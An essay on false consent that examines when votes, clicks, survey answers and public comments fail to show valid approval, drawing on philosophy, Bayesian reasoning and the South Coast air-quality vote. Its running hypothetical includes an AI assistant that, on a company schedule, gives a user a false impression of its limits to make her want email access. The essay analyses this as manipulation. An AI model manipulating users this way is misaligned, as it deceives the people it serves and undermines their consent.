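# False consent: how votes, clicks, surveys and public enthusiasm can show approval that people have not validly given

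## What valid consent requires and how a yes can lack it

False consent is a yes that someone treats as permission although the person who gave it did not validly consent. Valid consent is agreement that gives another party permission. An affirmative signal is any recorded yes, such as a vote, a click on "accept", a survey answer, a star rating, a favourable comment, or continued use of a product. Governments, hospitals, researchers and companies rely on affirmative signals because they cannot directly observe whether people consent, and people who give such a signal have often validly consented.

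Suppose a user opens an AI assistant's app and a window covers the screen, offering to connect the assistant to her email so that it can answer questions about her messages. A large button reads "Accept" and a small grey one reads "Not now". The terms, which are behind a link, add that the company may also use her email to train future models. She clicks "Accept", and the company records her account number, the time and her acceptance. What may it now do with her email?

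Consent is an act that changes what other people are allowed to do. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd, quoted in Sommers's *Commonsense Consent* (2020), wrote that it turns "a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (Simmons, 1979) gives a more exact account. The person consenting gives someone else a special right to act in an area where normally only she is free to act. She does this by expressing an intention to give that right, and she takes on a duty not to interfere. Consent in this sense is different from a mood or a preference, since a user might love the idea of a feature without having permitted it, or permit a feature she rather dislikes.

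### Authorising something and satisfying the rules

People in medicine have argued for decades about the difference between saying yes and giving permission. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, hold that "informed consent" has two different meanings. In the first, a patient autonomously authorises a treatment: she substantially understands it, is not substantially controlled by others, and intentionally gives the doctor permission to go ahead. Going along with the treatment is not enough, because a patient may submit to a doctor much as a child submits to a spanking from the school principal, without authorising it.

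In the second meaning, consent is whatever satisfies the institution's rules, which may require a signature, a witness, a waiting period or a minimum age. Faden and Beauchamp call this effective consent, and remark that people sometimes misleadingly call it "valid". Institutions like it because they can monitor and enforce it.

Either kind of consent can occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, aged nineteen, who gives a kidney to her injured twin after long talks with the surgeons and years of expecting to be asked. She clearly authorises the operation, but the legal age for consenting to surgery in her state is twenty-one, so her consent is not effective and her parents sue. The opposite case is much more common. Hospital staff say "consenting the patient" to mean getting a signature on a form.

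Clicking "Accept" very probably satisfies the rules the company wrote, but that does not show that the user authorised anything.

In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), Miller and Wertheimer reject Faden and Beauchamp's view that valid consent to clinical research must be an autonomous authorisation, and look instead at whether the two parties dealt fairly with each other. *Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* argues against separating Faden and Beauchamp's two meanings of consent at all. These disputes matter more when a patient misunderstands a form that an honest doctor explained well than when a company hides the important fact behind a link, because in the second case the user's understanding and the company's fairness both look doubtful.

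### Six conditions

A yes is supposed to carry a decision from one person to another, and it does so only if six channel conditions hold. The yes must come from someone entitled to decide (authorship). She must know what she is deciding (understanding), be able to decide otherwise (refusal), and have formed the wish herself (independence). Her yes must be taken as permission only for what she agreed to (scope), and it must be written down correctly (recording).

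Authorship requires that the yes come from a real person who is competent to decide and entitled to decide this particular thing. It fails if the click came from the user's nine-year-old, or from a program that she had told to get rid of pop-ups. Her inbox also contains letters from other people, such as her sister, whose privacy she is not entitled to give away. Similarly, Singh (2022) argues in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* that a software agent posting a picture of its user with her friends needs the friends' consent as well as hers.

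She also has to understand the material facts, meaning the ones that could change her answer. Her consent depends on what she understood, which may differ from what the company disclosed. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a physician undergoing a familiar procedure can give well-informed consent with no disclosure at all. Most software instead relies on disclosure, under a doctrine called "notice and choice", in which companies tell people what they will do with their information and then ask them to agree. Singh thinks this doctrine spread because it is easy to implement, and he argues that users can't work out how companies will combine and share their information. If our user never opened the link, she did not know about the training.

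The refusal condition requires that a person be able to say no in practice, both now and later. Political philosophers have argued over this condition for centuries. John Locke held that anyone who owns land in a country, or even travels on its highways, tacitly consents to its government. As Simmons observes, if living somewhere counts as consent, then every government, including a tyranny, has the consent of all its residents. David Hume replied to Locke in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from one day's wages to the next has no real choice about leaving. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. The man's staying aboard does not show that he consents to the captain's rule.

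Simmons does not conclude that silence never counts. In his example a chairman tells the board that next week's meeting will move to Tuesday, asks for objections, and hears none. The members have consented. But he thinks silence can mean this only under five conditions:

1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows it.
2. There is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
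3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences.

A chairman who asked objectors to signal by cutting off an arm would violate the last two conditions, that dissent be reasonably easy to express and that it not seriously harm the dissenter. If he instead accepted only a perfect back handspring as an objection, he would violate only the fourth condition, because dissent would be too hard to express.

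Choosing "Not now" is easy, but if refusing meant losing an assistant that held three years of a user's work, it might not meet Simmons's fifth condition, that dissent must not be extremely harmful to the person dissenting. Simmons admits that he cannot draw the line precisely, though he thinks a board member's nervousness about speaking to the chairman is too slight to matter. The Scholars Strategy Network's page on Roseanna Sommers summarises laboratory experiments that give some reason to be less sure of that. Almost everyone handed over their phone for a search when asked, while far fewer people in a separate sample called such a search reasonable. Reading people a statement of their rights first had limited effect. These results don't prove that anyone felt forced, but they suggest that people can find it hard to refuse even when they are formally free to.

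Withdrawing consent later raises a different problem. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) note in *Can AI be Consentful?* that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people withdraw consent at any time, but that removing the influence of their data from a trained model is extremely hard. Retraining is slow and costly, and may still leave traces. If the user disconnects her inbox in March, she probably can't take back what a model learned from it in February.

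In a variation of this story, the assistant had spent the month before the window appeared remarking, each time it failed to find something, how much more it could do with access to her mail. By the time she clicked, she did want the feature, and the company had helped to make her want it. The independence condition requires that the party seeking agreement did not manufacture the wish behind it. Faden and Beauchamp's "substantial absence of control by others" partly covers this condition. But ordinary persuasion shapes wishes too, so independence needs more defending than the other conditions. The defence depends on how little a yes can prove when the person asking for it helped to produce it.

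The scope of consent is simpler. The company may not treat her yes to one thing as a yes to another. Sommers reports that American law limits police searches in the same way, so officers who get permission to look for certain items may not search for anything they like. People can give broad permission if they want to, but Pistilli and Trevelin say that with generative AI, nobody can foresee what such permission will cover. Their example is a voice actor who agrees to let a model use his recordings for audiobooks. The same model could be used to make his voice endorse a politician or deliver hate speech.

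Finally, the record has to be accurate. The log might show "Accept" because she tapped a corner of the window to make it go away. Or the company might count everyone who kept using the app as having agreed, and then announce that its users have chosen to help train its models. Simmons distinguishes an act that is a sign of consent from one that merely "implies" it. Joining a game of baseball may bind you to accept the umpire's decisions, even though you never consented to them. Perhaps using an app also binds people to something, but that would need a separate argument, and it wouldn't justify recording that they consented.

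These six conditions are a working synthesis that no single author sets out, and someone else could reasonably divide them differently. Much of the list comes from Simmons's five conditions and from the nine criteria for consent that Singh drew up for AI systems, as the table shows.

| Condition | Simmons on tacit consent | Singh's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | The person is awake and aware | Mental fitness; legal criteria such as age |
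| Understanding | The person knows that consent is at issue, how to object and by when | True and complete beliefs; intention; attention; no misleading by the other party |
| Refusal | Time to object, an easy way to do it, no severe consequences | No coercion |
| Independence | Only the general demand that consent be voluntary | In part: no subjugation by the other party |
| Scope | Not a separate condition | Not a separate criterion |
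| Recording | Rules for when silence counts as a yes | In part: consent must be observable |

Neither author treats the ability to withdraw consent later as a separate condition. That condition comes from data protection, where a yes can have effects for years.

### Refusal, regret and willingness

If the user had clicked "Not now" and the company had connected her inbox anyway, it would have overridden a refusal. That is a different wrong from false consent, and it is easier to catch because the record contradicts what the company did, whereas in false consent the record shows approval.

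Whether consent is valid depends on how the yes came about, not on how the person feels afterward or how good the bargain was. If she clicks with all six conditions in place and later regrets it, her consent was still valid when she gave it. Being delighted with the feature would not repair a defective yes, either. John Rawls held that consent to clearly unjust institutions creates no obligation, since such institutions are themselves a kind of extortion. Simmons replies that a person can freely make a promise to a scoundrel, and I think most readers would agree that he is right.

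Underlying willingness, meaning whether a person would say yes if the channel conditions held, is the hardest to keep separate. Suppose the company ran a scrupulous test and found that, with all the facts in front of them, nine in ten users would accept the feature and one in ten would refuse. The nine in ten would still not have agreed, even if the result made the bad window seem harmless. Simmons puts "he would have consented" among the things that can imply consent without being consent, since on his account only the act itself hands over the right. The test result would give the company an excellent reason to ask users properly.

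### What people count as consent

Most philosophers of consent think that a serious lie defeats it, but most people don't. Sommers gave American adults short stories in which one person tells a flat lie about something the other has called a deal-breaker. In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, Frank falsely tells her that he isn't married, and she agrees to sleep with him. A hundred respondents rated how far Ellen had consented on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average was 77, and about a third gave the full 100. They still thought Frank had behaved badly, rating the wrongness of his behaviour 85 out of 100. In other stories, the average consent rating was 67 when a surgeon lied about insurance cover, 73 when a house seller lied about termites, and 82 when police lied about what they were looking for.

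Sommers tested whether respondents took "consent" to mean only that someone said yes by replacing the lie with blackmail. The woman says yes in both stories, but the average consent rating fell from 76 for the lie to 31 for the threat. In another experiment, a surgeon fixes a patient's bunion while she is under anaesthetic for something else. The consent rating was 8 when she had refused the extra operation and 42 when the surgeon had lied to get her agreement. Since 42 is below the midpoint, respondents do not accept every yes obtained by deception as consent, but they clearly gave this one some weight.

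People think some lies undermine consent more than others. When a man climbed into bed pretending to be his twin brother, the woman's boyfriend, the rating dropped to 26. Sommers proposes that people care whether a lie concerns the essence of the act, and she tested this with 604 respondents and three stories. In one, a man named Brett volunteers for a professor's demonstration examination because he wants to help medical students learn. Respondents saw less consent when the professor lied about which part of Brett's body he would examine than when he lied about whether the students would learn anything, even though they judged that the students' learning mattered more to Brett.

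A follow-up article, *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023), warns that the explanation based on "essence" is circular unless researchers can measure essence without relying on notions of consent. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, found the same pattern in the answers of large language models playing the part of respondents. That result is informative about the models but adds no new evidence about people.

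Sommers says explicitly that survey data cannot settle whether deceived people validly consent, and that community views can be wrong. Between an eighth and a half of her respondents, depending on the story, disagreed with the majority. Of the six conditions, ordinary people seem fairly strict about refusal and scope and lax about understanding.

If the company had lied to our user about the training, many people would still say that she consented, and she might say so herself. One of Sommers's respondents said that a doctor had once lied to him about whether his insurance covered a procedure. He thought he might have had grounds to sue, but still felt that he had consented of his own free will. So a company that cites a lack of complaints, or asks its users whether they consented, may be measuring how people use the word rather than whether their consent was valid.

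### Older names for the problem

People have worried about manufactured agreement for about a century. Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, wrote of the "manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922). He argued that people respond to pictures of the world in their heads, and that whoever controls access to the facts can do much to shape those pictures. Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations trade, described his own work as "the engineering of consent" in a 1947 essay with that title. He meant it as praise, and thought the freedom to persuade was the heart of democracy. Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky took Lippmann's phrase for *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), in which they argued that ownership, advertising and dependence on official sources lead American news media to build support for the powerful without needing a censor.

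All three phrases concern what happens to opinion before anyone asks for a yes, so they are mostly about independence. They don't cover a child clicking on her mother's phone or a closed window being logged as "Accept".

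## Why approval is weak evidence when the party seeking it shaped the setting

Suppose that 92% of the people who saw the email window clicked "Accept", and the company cites this as proof that its users want the feature. The strength of that evidence depends on what share of the people who did not want the feature clicked "Accept" anyway, which the company has left out. If nearly all of them did, because they barely noticed the grey button or just wanted the window gone, the figure would have been high whatever users wanted.

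The company also designed the window, so it had a large say in that missing number.

### What a single yes shows

In a particular setting, a willing person says yes with probability p, and an unwilling person with probability q. "Willing" here means that the person would say yes if all six channel conditions held. After seeing a yes, an observer uses Bayes' theorem to update the odds that the person is willing, multiplying her initial odds by the likelihood ratio, p divided by q.

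Suppose first that the window is fair, with two buttons of the same size and the clause about training in plain view. Perhaps 95% of willing people accept, and 10% of unwilling people do, some of them by accident. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. An observer who began with even odds that our user was willing should, after seeing the user accept, raise them to 9.5 to 1, or a probability of about 90%.

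Suppose that 99% of willing people and 90% of unwilling people accept when the window has the big button and the hidden terms. The ratio is then 1.1, so an acceptance raises the same observer's estimate that the person is willing from 50% to only 52%, even though the click and the log entry are identical in both cases.

A weak yes is not evidence that the user is unwilling. If the observer had good reason beforehand to think the user was 80% likely to be willing, a yes from the second window raises that to about 81%. She may well be right to think the user is willing, but almost all of her evidence for this came before the click.

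### What 92% shows

The same reasoning works for a whole population. Let w be the share of people who are willing. Among everyone asked, a share wp are willing and say yes, and a share (1 − w)q are unwilling and say yes. The overall share of yeses, Y, is the sum of the two:

Y = wp + (1 − w)q = q + w(p − q)

Solving for w gives:

w = (Y − q) / (p − q)

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen set it out for that purpose in 1978. Here, an unwilling person who says yes corresponds to a healthy person who tests positive.

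For simplicity, assume every willing person says yes, so p = 1. If 92% of users accept, the share who are willing depends on q as follows.

| Chance that an unwilling person says yes (q) | Share of users who are willing (w) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 91% |
| 0.50 | 84% |
| 0.80 | 60% |
| 0.85 | 47% |
| 0.90 | 20% |
| 0.91 | 11% |
| 0.92 | 0% |

The willing share, w, falls steeply because each refusal represents more unwilling people as q rises. If every willing person says yes, then the 8% who said no are all unwilling. When q is 0.10, nine in ten unwilling people manage to refuse, so the 8% are nearly all the unwilling people. When q is 0.90, only one in ten manages it, so the 8% represent ten times their number, and 80% of users are unwilling. Raising q to 0.91 makes each refusal represent about eleven people and cuts the willing share almost in half. At 0.92, the company would get the same figure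 even if nobody wanted the feature.

The formula divides people into the willing and the unwilling, though some will have no settled view, and it treats p and q as averages over people who differ a lot. Correcting these simplifications would not make the 92% good evidence of willingness. The company's log contains only yeses and noes, so the company cannot tell from it which yeses came from unwilling people. Estimating q requires other information, such as a comparison with a different presentation. The phone-search experiments suggest that q can be high.

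### Why a million clicks don't help

The company's very large number of clicks makes its results more reliable only by reducing chance error. With 10,000 users, the margin of chance error on the 92% is about half a percentage point either way. If the company knew that q was exactly 0.90, the margin on w would be about five points, because the formula divides by p − q, which is only 0.10. With a million users, that margin would shrink to half a point.

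But the company doesn't know q exactly. If q is known only to be between 0.85 and 0.92, the willing share could be anywhere from 47% down to zero. Even a million clicks wouldn't narrow that range, because every user sees the same grey button and so every answer has the same bias.

If the user accepts ten such windows, her ten answers are not much stronger evidence than one, because they are not independent. If she clicked "Accept" the first time because she always clicks the large button, she probably clicked it the other nine times for the same reason, and the tenth click adds close to nothing. If her answers were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply, and 1.1 to the tenth power is about 2.6, enough to take an observer from even odds to 72%.

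### Choosing the setting that gets the most yeses

Product teams often choose between designs by showing each one to a random group of users and keeping whichever gets more acceptances. Suppose that half of the users want the feature. An even-handed window that 95% of willing users and 10% of unwilling users accept gets 52.5% acceptance overall. A window with a big accept button, which 99% of willing users and 90% of unwilling users accept, gets 94.5%, so the team keeps it. Of the 42 percentage points gained, 2 come from willing people who would otherwise have missed the button, and 40 come from people who don't want the feature.

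This can happen without anyone on the team intending it. Most willing people say yes to any reasonable window, so p starts near its maximum. Once it gets there, only unwilling people are left to win over. But if a form is so long that half of the willing people give up before the end, shortening it will raise p, and the extra yeses are valid. A rise in acceptance is therefore not suspicious in itself. However, an observer who learns that a company tried forty windows and kept the most successful should expect a higher q than if it had used its first design. Systems that learn from people's approval can make this selection automatically, across many more settings.

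It matters who shaped the setting, even if that party was sincere. A neutral body's mistakes in writing a question may push answers in either direction, but if the party that wants a yes writes it and can see which version gets more yeses, the remaining errors will mostly be in its favour.

### What a no shows

The likelihood ratio for a refusal is the chance that an unwilling person refuses divided by the chance that a willing person does, or (1 − q)/(1 − p). For the window with the big button, this is 0.10/0.01, or 10. Someone who starts at even odds should be 52% confident that the user is willing after a yes from that window, and 91% confident that the user is unwilling after a no. The no is stronger evidence because hardly anyone refuses by accident when the whole screen is set up to make them accept.

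This depends on willing people almost never saying no, but some might refuse because the pressure irritates them. If 5% did, p would fall to 0.95, the ratio for a no would fall to 2, and the observer would be only 67% sure that a person who said no was unwilling. Pressure can therefore make refusals weaker evidence too, though it usually weakens acceptances first.

A yes can be informative when the setting discourages it. Suppose a company left a feature off by default and put the switch four menus deep. Perhaps one in five people who wanted the feature would find the switch, and one in a thousand who didn't want it would turn it on by mistake. Someone who wanted the feature would then be 200 times as likely to turn it on as someone who didn't. The approval rate would be low, but the company would know much more about what a few thousand such users wanted than it could learn from a million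 people who clicked a big button.

### When the asker produced the wish

The discussion so far assumes that people were already willing when the window appeared. In one version of the story, though, the assistant's remarks about email access over the course of a month had helped make the user want the feature. Her yes might then be excellent evidence that she was willing, but it would not show that the company may rely on willingness it helped create. Political theorists have studied that problem mostly in relation to governments and employers.

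Steven Lukes, a political sociologist, argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that the most effective use of power is to shape what people want. Earlier writers had looked for power in who wins open disputes, or in who can keep a dispute off the agenda. But if people can be brought to want what suits the powerful, no dispute will arise. Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago acted against its smoke in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and still dominated, waited until 1962, although the company had rarely opposed controls in public. Its reputation seems to have been enough to delay action. Lukes argued that people would presumably rather not be poisoned, as long as clean air didn't cost them their jobs. A lack of complaints in Gary in 1955 would therefore have been weak evidence that residents accepted the smoke.

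That reply relies on a claim about what is really in people's interests. The claim is convincing for poison but much less so for an email feature, which sensible people might or might not want.

Jon Elster, a social theorist, doubted that the powerful usually shape people's desires. In *Sour Grapes* (1983) he asked whether Lukes meant that rulers deliberately instil convenient desires, or only that some desires happen to be convenient for rulers. He thought people often resign themselves without rulers causing it. His model is the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning one that adjusts to whatever is available without the person choosing or noticing the change. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want only what one can have, as the Stoics recommended.

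People often adapt their preferences to the options they have, which makes their contentment less reliable as evidence. The fox in the fable calls the grapes sour because he can't reach them. He would have called them sweet if the branch had been lower, so his opinion is no evidence of how they taste. Similarly, if a company withdrew the version of its assistant that works without access to email, the users who stayed might come to prefer the version that reads their messages, without anyone persuading them. Elster offers a partial check. If a person is free both to do something and not to do it, then necessity did not shape her wish to do it. Approval from users who could choose either version is therefore better evidence than approval from users who only ever had one.

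### Williams's critical theory principle

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, gave the best-known statement of the idea that some acceptance doesn't count. He asked what separates a government from a group that has merely won, and answered that a state claiming authority over people must offer each of them a justification of its power, and that its ability to coerce them cannot be that justification. The Spartans claimed no such authority over the Helots, whom they had enslaved and openly treated as enemies. For a time, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on the Helots on taking office. A state that coerces people and also tells them they would be wrong to fight back does claim authority over them, so it owes them a justification.

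Williams argued that a state cannot show its power is justified merely by showing that its subjects accept its justification, because coercive power can drill people into accepting it. His critical theory principle therefore holds that acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. He considered the principle sound and thought the difficulty lay in deciding when power has "produced" acceptance in the relevant sense.

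Williams had worked on this difficulty in *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of his earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He asks whether the people who hold a belief would give it up if they properly understood how they came to hold it. He says it is not enough to point out that a belief suits the powerful, because that doesn't show that their power caused it. He also doesn't accept the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's proposal to ask what people would agree on in an ideal conversation, free of improper power, because nobody can say in general, before the conversation starts, which kinds of power would be improper.

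Much depends on what they bring to this exercise. If they judge the history of the belief using all the beliefs they now have, nearly everything will pass. If they judge it from a completely foreign point of view, the test adds nothing to that point of view. So Williams imagines disadvantaged people starting from where they are and reasoning in steps:

1. The way our society distributes power and advantages is basically just.
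2. We believe this only because members of the more powerful group, the "instructors", trained us to.
3. The instructors are in a good position to tell us that the system is just only if it is just, because their authority comes from the system.
4. There are perfectly good explanations of why the instructors believe in their own authority, and therefore of why they teach us that the system is just, which do not imply that it is.

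By the fourth step, people have no reason left to accept what the instructors told them, even if the instructors are completely sincere.

The fourth step is a claim about a likelihood ratio, although Williams doesn't put it this way. If the instructors would teach that the system is just even if it weren't, and their pupils would believe them either way, then the pupils' belief is about as probable in an unjust system as in a just one. Their approval therefore can't show that the system is just, though it may show what they think. Similarly, if the assistant would have made the same remarks about email access however useful it was, the user's eventual enthusiasm is poor evidence that the feature is any good.

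Williams goes further and concludes that the system is unjust, since the instructors are plainly better off and nothing now justifies it. The four steps alone don't establish this, because a bad argument for an arrangement doesn't show that the arrangement is bad. An account of consent needs only the weaker claim that the acceptance can't justify the system.

Williams's principle also needs some adjustment before it applies to a company. The 2005 version concerns coercive power, and an app maker can't imprison anyone. The four steps don't mention coercion, but they depend on people having no independent way to check what they have been taught. A user can usually check with friends, product reviews and rival apps. The principle applies to her most clearly where the company controls the information, as when the assistant is her only source on what it could do with her mail.

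Suppose she then learns what happened during the month. If the assistant really had failed to find things that were in her inbox, and said so, she still wants the feature. If the company had scheduled the remarks because they increased acceptance, and the assistant could have found half of the missing items without her email, she is annoyed and disconnects it. Her wish passes Williams's test in the first case and fails it in the second, although the company influenced her in both.

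### What the test detects

Williams wanted to tell legitimate rule from domination. In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Aytac (2022) argues that the critical theory principle instead detects circular reasoning, in which people trust the ruler because the ruler trained them to, and that this can occur without domination.

In his example, a ruler discriminates against one group, the outsiders. This gives everyone else, the insiders, a strong sense of shared identity with the ruler, and out of that loyalty they accept the ruler's claim to govern. The ruler's coercive power has produced their acceptance, so it fails the principle. But the ruler coerced the outsiders, and the insiders only felt the effects. Similarly, a citizen who hears that the police have caught a local attacker may start walking home late and get careless about other dangers, but the police haven't coerced her.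 The ruler isn't necessarily deceiving the insiders either, since the ruler may feel the same loyalty.

Aytac therefore adds a condition. Acceptance should not count if the power in question is its only cause and someone also exercises that power, directly or indirectly, over the people whose acceptance is at stake. Indoctrination in compulsory schools meets both conditions, as does censorship, where a state intimidates the press and then knows things it has prevented its citizens from knowing.

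This is a good objection to Williams's account of legitimate states, but it is weaker against the use of his principle here. We can judge how much the insiders' approval proves without knowing whether they are victims of domination. If their loyalty would have led them to approve of any ruler who treated the outsiders badly, their approval is weak evidence that this one governs well. It is harder to say whether their approval is defective as permission. Nobody coerced them or hid anything from them, and on Aytac's version their approval would count.

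Aytac also warns against disqualifying every belief that people formed badly. Passion, group loyalty and lack of time affect nearly all political judgement, so a strict enough standard would leave no government with any valid support. It would also leave no company with valid approval from its customers. Independence therefore has to depend on what the party seeking approval did, because almost no one would meet a requirement to reason well.

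Prinz and Rossi raise a different worry in *Political Realism as Ideology Critique*. Williams wanted his theory of legitimacy to avoid resting on moral principles from outside politics, and they suspect that the critical theory principle relies on one, the ideal of autonomy. They point to his remark that people have an interest in not being in the power of another, especially when they don't recognise that power. This may be a problem for Williams, but a theory of consent can rely on autonomy openly, because consent already presupposes that certain decisions belong to the person making them.

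### Every preference has causes

The obvious objection to Lukes and Williams is that all wishes have causes. People learn what to want from their parents, schools, friends and shops. If approval were invalid whenever the wish behind it had a cause, no approval would be valid.

Williams accepts that a belief isn't discredited just because somebody caused it, or even because somebody's power caused it. Children are made to learn geography, but they don't stop believing it when they realize this. Teachers have no obvious reason to teach it unless it has a good chance of being true, and the lessons give pupils other ways to check it, such as going to see where the Danube runs.

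A cause of someone's approval matters if it would have produced the same approval whether or not the proposal deserved it. The user's taste for a tidy inbox may come from her mother, but unlike her mother, the company had a stake in whether it could train a model on the user's email.

Srinivasan's *Whistling a Thin Tune* gives another reason not to treat a history as a refutation. She calls the fear that learning about the accidental origins of our beliefs will discredit them "genealogical anxiety". In other work, Williams tried to calm this fear by separating science from ethics. He thought a change of outlook is vindicated if people on both sides of it have reason, by their own standards, to call it an improvement. Followers of Newton had such a reason to accept Einstein, but defenders of the old French monarchy had none to accept liberalism, so the success of liberal ideas need not mean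 that their supporters won an argument.

Srinivasan objects that he applied this standard unevenly. He compared liberalism with its most distant rivals but modern science only with its close ancestors, leaving out the religious outlooks whose followers had no reason of their own to accept science. Requiring approval from the followers of every rival outlook would count against science too, while requiring it from the followers of only one would let almost any change pass. She also thinks it would be absurd to conclude that we can't know genocide is wrong merely because we might have been taught differently in another culture.

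Her criticism also applies to individual changes of mind. Asking whether a person's earlier self would have endorsed the change is a poor test of whether a new wish is genuine, because a company can nearly always find some earlier attitude that supports the change ("you did say you wanted to save time"), and a critic can nearly always find one that doesn't. An account of how the wish changed should identify specifically what the interested party did and explain why that would have worked even if the offer had been bad.

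### Persuasion and manipulation

Honest persuasion also shapes what people want, and a company is allowed to argue for its product. Williams concedes that persuasion is a kind of power however rationally someone uses it, and he calls much successful education "a benign form of seduction". He doesn't think anyone can separate rational from irrational persuaders in general terms.

Other philosophers have tried to define manipulation. Robert Noggle, in "Manipulative Actions" (1996), compares the manipulator to someone moving another person's psychological levers away from their ideal settings, for example by trying to make her believe something he thinks false or feel more guilt than he thinks she should. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, writing about online manipulation in 2019, define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Aytac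 stresses unequal access to information. The manipulator knows what he is concealing, whereas in a shared delusion neither party knows the truth.

These accounts disagree about some cases, but they agree about the scheduled remarks. The company hid the schedule, knew how the remarks affected acceptance, and knowingly gave the user a false impression of the assistant's limits. If the assistant had said once, truthfully, that it could answer more questions with access to her email, and that the company would also train on her messages, it would have been trying to persuade her. She could have checked the claim, and knowing why the company made it would not have weakened it.

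It helps to ask whether the influence would still have worked if the person had known about it, and whether the persuader would have said the same thing if it had been false. Neither question is decisive. Nagging is completely open and often works, but it wears down the ability to refuse, so it belongs under refusal rather than independence. A gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet affects people's feelings before their reasoning, and most smokers know that and may be glad of it. Some people have been shaped so thoroughly that they would endorse the shaping if they heard about it. Williams notices something like this in *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that drugs and conditions its members into contentment. They have stopped asking whether their situation is just, so his test has hardly any belief to apply to, and he says that we have to condemn the system on other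 grounds.

Consent won by honest persuasion can be fully valid and still be weak evidence that the offer was good. A salesman who sincerely believes in everything he sells will convince some customers to buy things they don't need. Their consent is valid, but he shouldn't cite his sales as proof of quality, because he is just as sincere when the product is bad.

### Who gets to call a yes false?

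Calling someone's yes "false" can be insulting and dangerous. Isaiah Berlin warned in "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958) that those who claim to know what a person's "real" self wants can ignore or bully the actual person on behalf of that self. Governments and parties have long claimed that people who disagreed with them suffered from false consciousness.

Paternalism usually means interfering with a person's choice for her own good. Finding that her consent was defective doesn't by itself justify that. It means the company lacks a permission it thought it had, but it doesn't show that she is unwilling or entitle anyone to answer for her. The remedy is to ask her again, properly. If she says yes knowing the facts, critics have no further grounds to dispute her consent, however foolish they think she is.

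That answer is right but leaves out the downside of asking again. If q was really 0.10, 91% of users wanted the feature, and the critic has taken it away from them until they answer a second window. Some will reasonably resent hearing that their first answer didn't count. So a critic ought to have some evidence that the setting was bad, and it seems fair to ask for more evidence the more harmless and reversible the feature is.

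Critics also object that people only call a yes false when they dislike it. Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, makes a philosophical version of this objection to Williams. He reads Williams's critical theory test as asking whether people would still accept a regime without its force and propaganda, and he denies that this question has a clear answer. A citizen whom the state indoctrinated as a child would have rejected the state in some of the lives she could have led without indoctrination, and supported it in others. Considering only the possibility closest to her actual life doesn't help much, because nobody has a good enough measure of closeness. Asking what a reasonable person would accept just shifts the argument to what counts as reasonable. Newey thinks that in practice observers' own politics will decide whether they see other people's acceptance as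 genuine.

He also points out that people still accept Boyle's Law even though a school forced it on them. This example doesn't count against the 2002 version of the test, which depends on what people would do if they learned the history of their belief, because people who learned how they came to believe Boyle's Law would go on believing it. The objection about unclear answers is harder to escape, because what people would do depends on who tells them the history and how. Newey calls it a "power loop" when an authority's attempt to justify itself is another exercise of the power in question. The company would create a power loop if it wrote a second window explaining how fairly it had designed the first.

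Newey is probably right much of the time about whole political systems, because no one can raise a country's citizens again without its schools. But researchers can often make the comparison for clicks and survey answers. They can show different users different windows, or tell half of them how the remarks came about and see how many change their minds. People will still argue about the choice of wording, but an opponent can repeat the measurement.

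The charge of bias is also a reason to examine refusals in the same way. Suppose a privacy group had falsely told users that the assistant would forward their email to their employers, and 92% had then clicked "Not now". Anyone who discounts the 92% acceptance rate as evidence of what users want should discount this refusal rate equally, since many people who would otherwise have accepted would have refused.

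Flawed approvals and flawed refusals differ in what they permit. If the company learns that lies produced the refusals, it may correct the lies and ask again, but it may not connect anybody's inbox in the meantime. Approval gives the company a right it didn't have before, so the company loses that right if the approval is defective, whereas a refusal leaves everyone's rights unchanged. A person doesn't need good reasons, or reasons of her own, to keep what already belongs to her.

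## Comments and survey responses with no real author

A yes is evidence of a person's wishes only if that person gave it. Public comments and survey answers usually arrive through software with a name or account number attached, and the people who receive them rarely check who sent them. If the named person didn't send the response, it isn't evidence of her approval, so there is no point in asking whether she understood the proposal or could have refused it.

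The person named on a comment or survey response may not exist, because the sender invented her. She may exist but have never heard of the proposal, because somebody took her name from a mailing list or from stolen data. Or an organisation may have written the message, shown it to her, and sent it when she agreed. Only in this last case can the message express her decision, much as people can express support by signing a petition they didn't write. But her agreement covers only what she saw. If the organisation showed her a slogan about lower bills and then sent a letter against a pollution rule, she didn't authorise the letter.

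An official who opens the email sees a name, a postcode and a paragraph of opinion in all of these cases.

### The South Coast vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have charged manufacturers a fee on gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. Agency staff estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. It rejected the rules 7 to 5.

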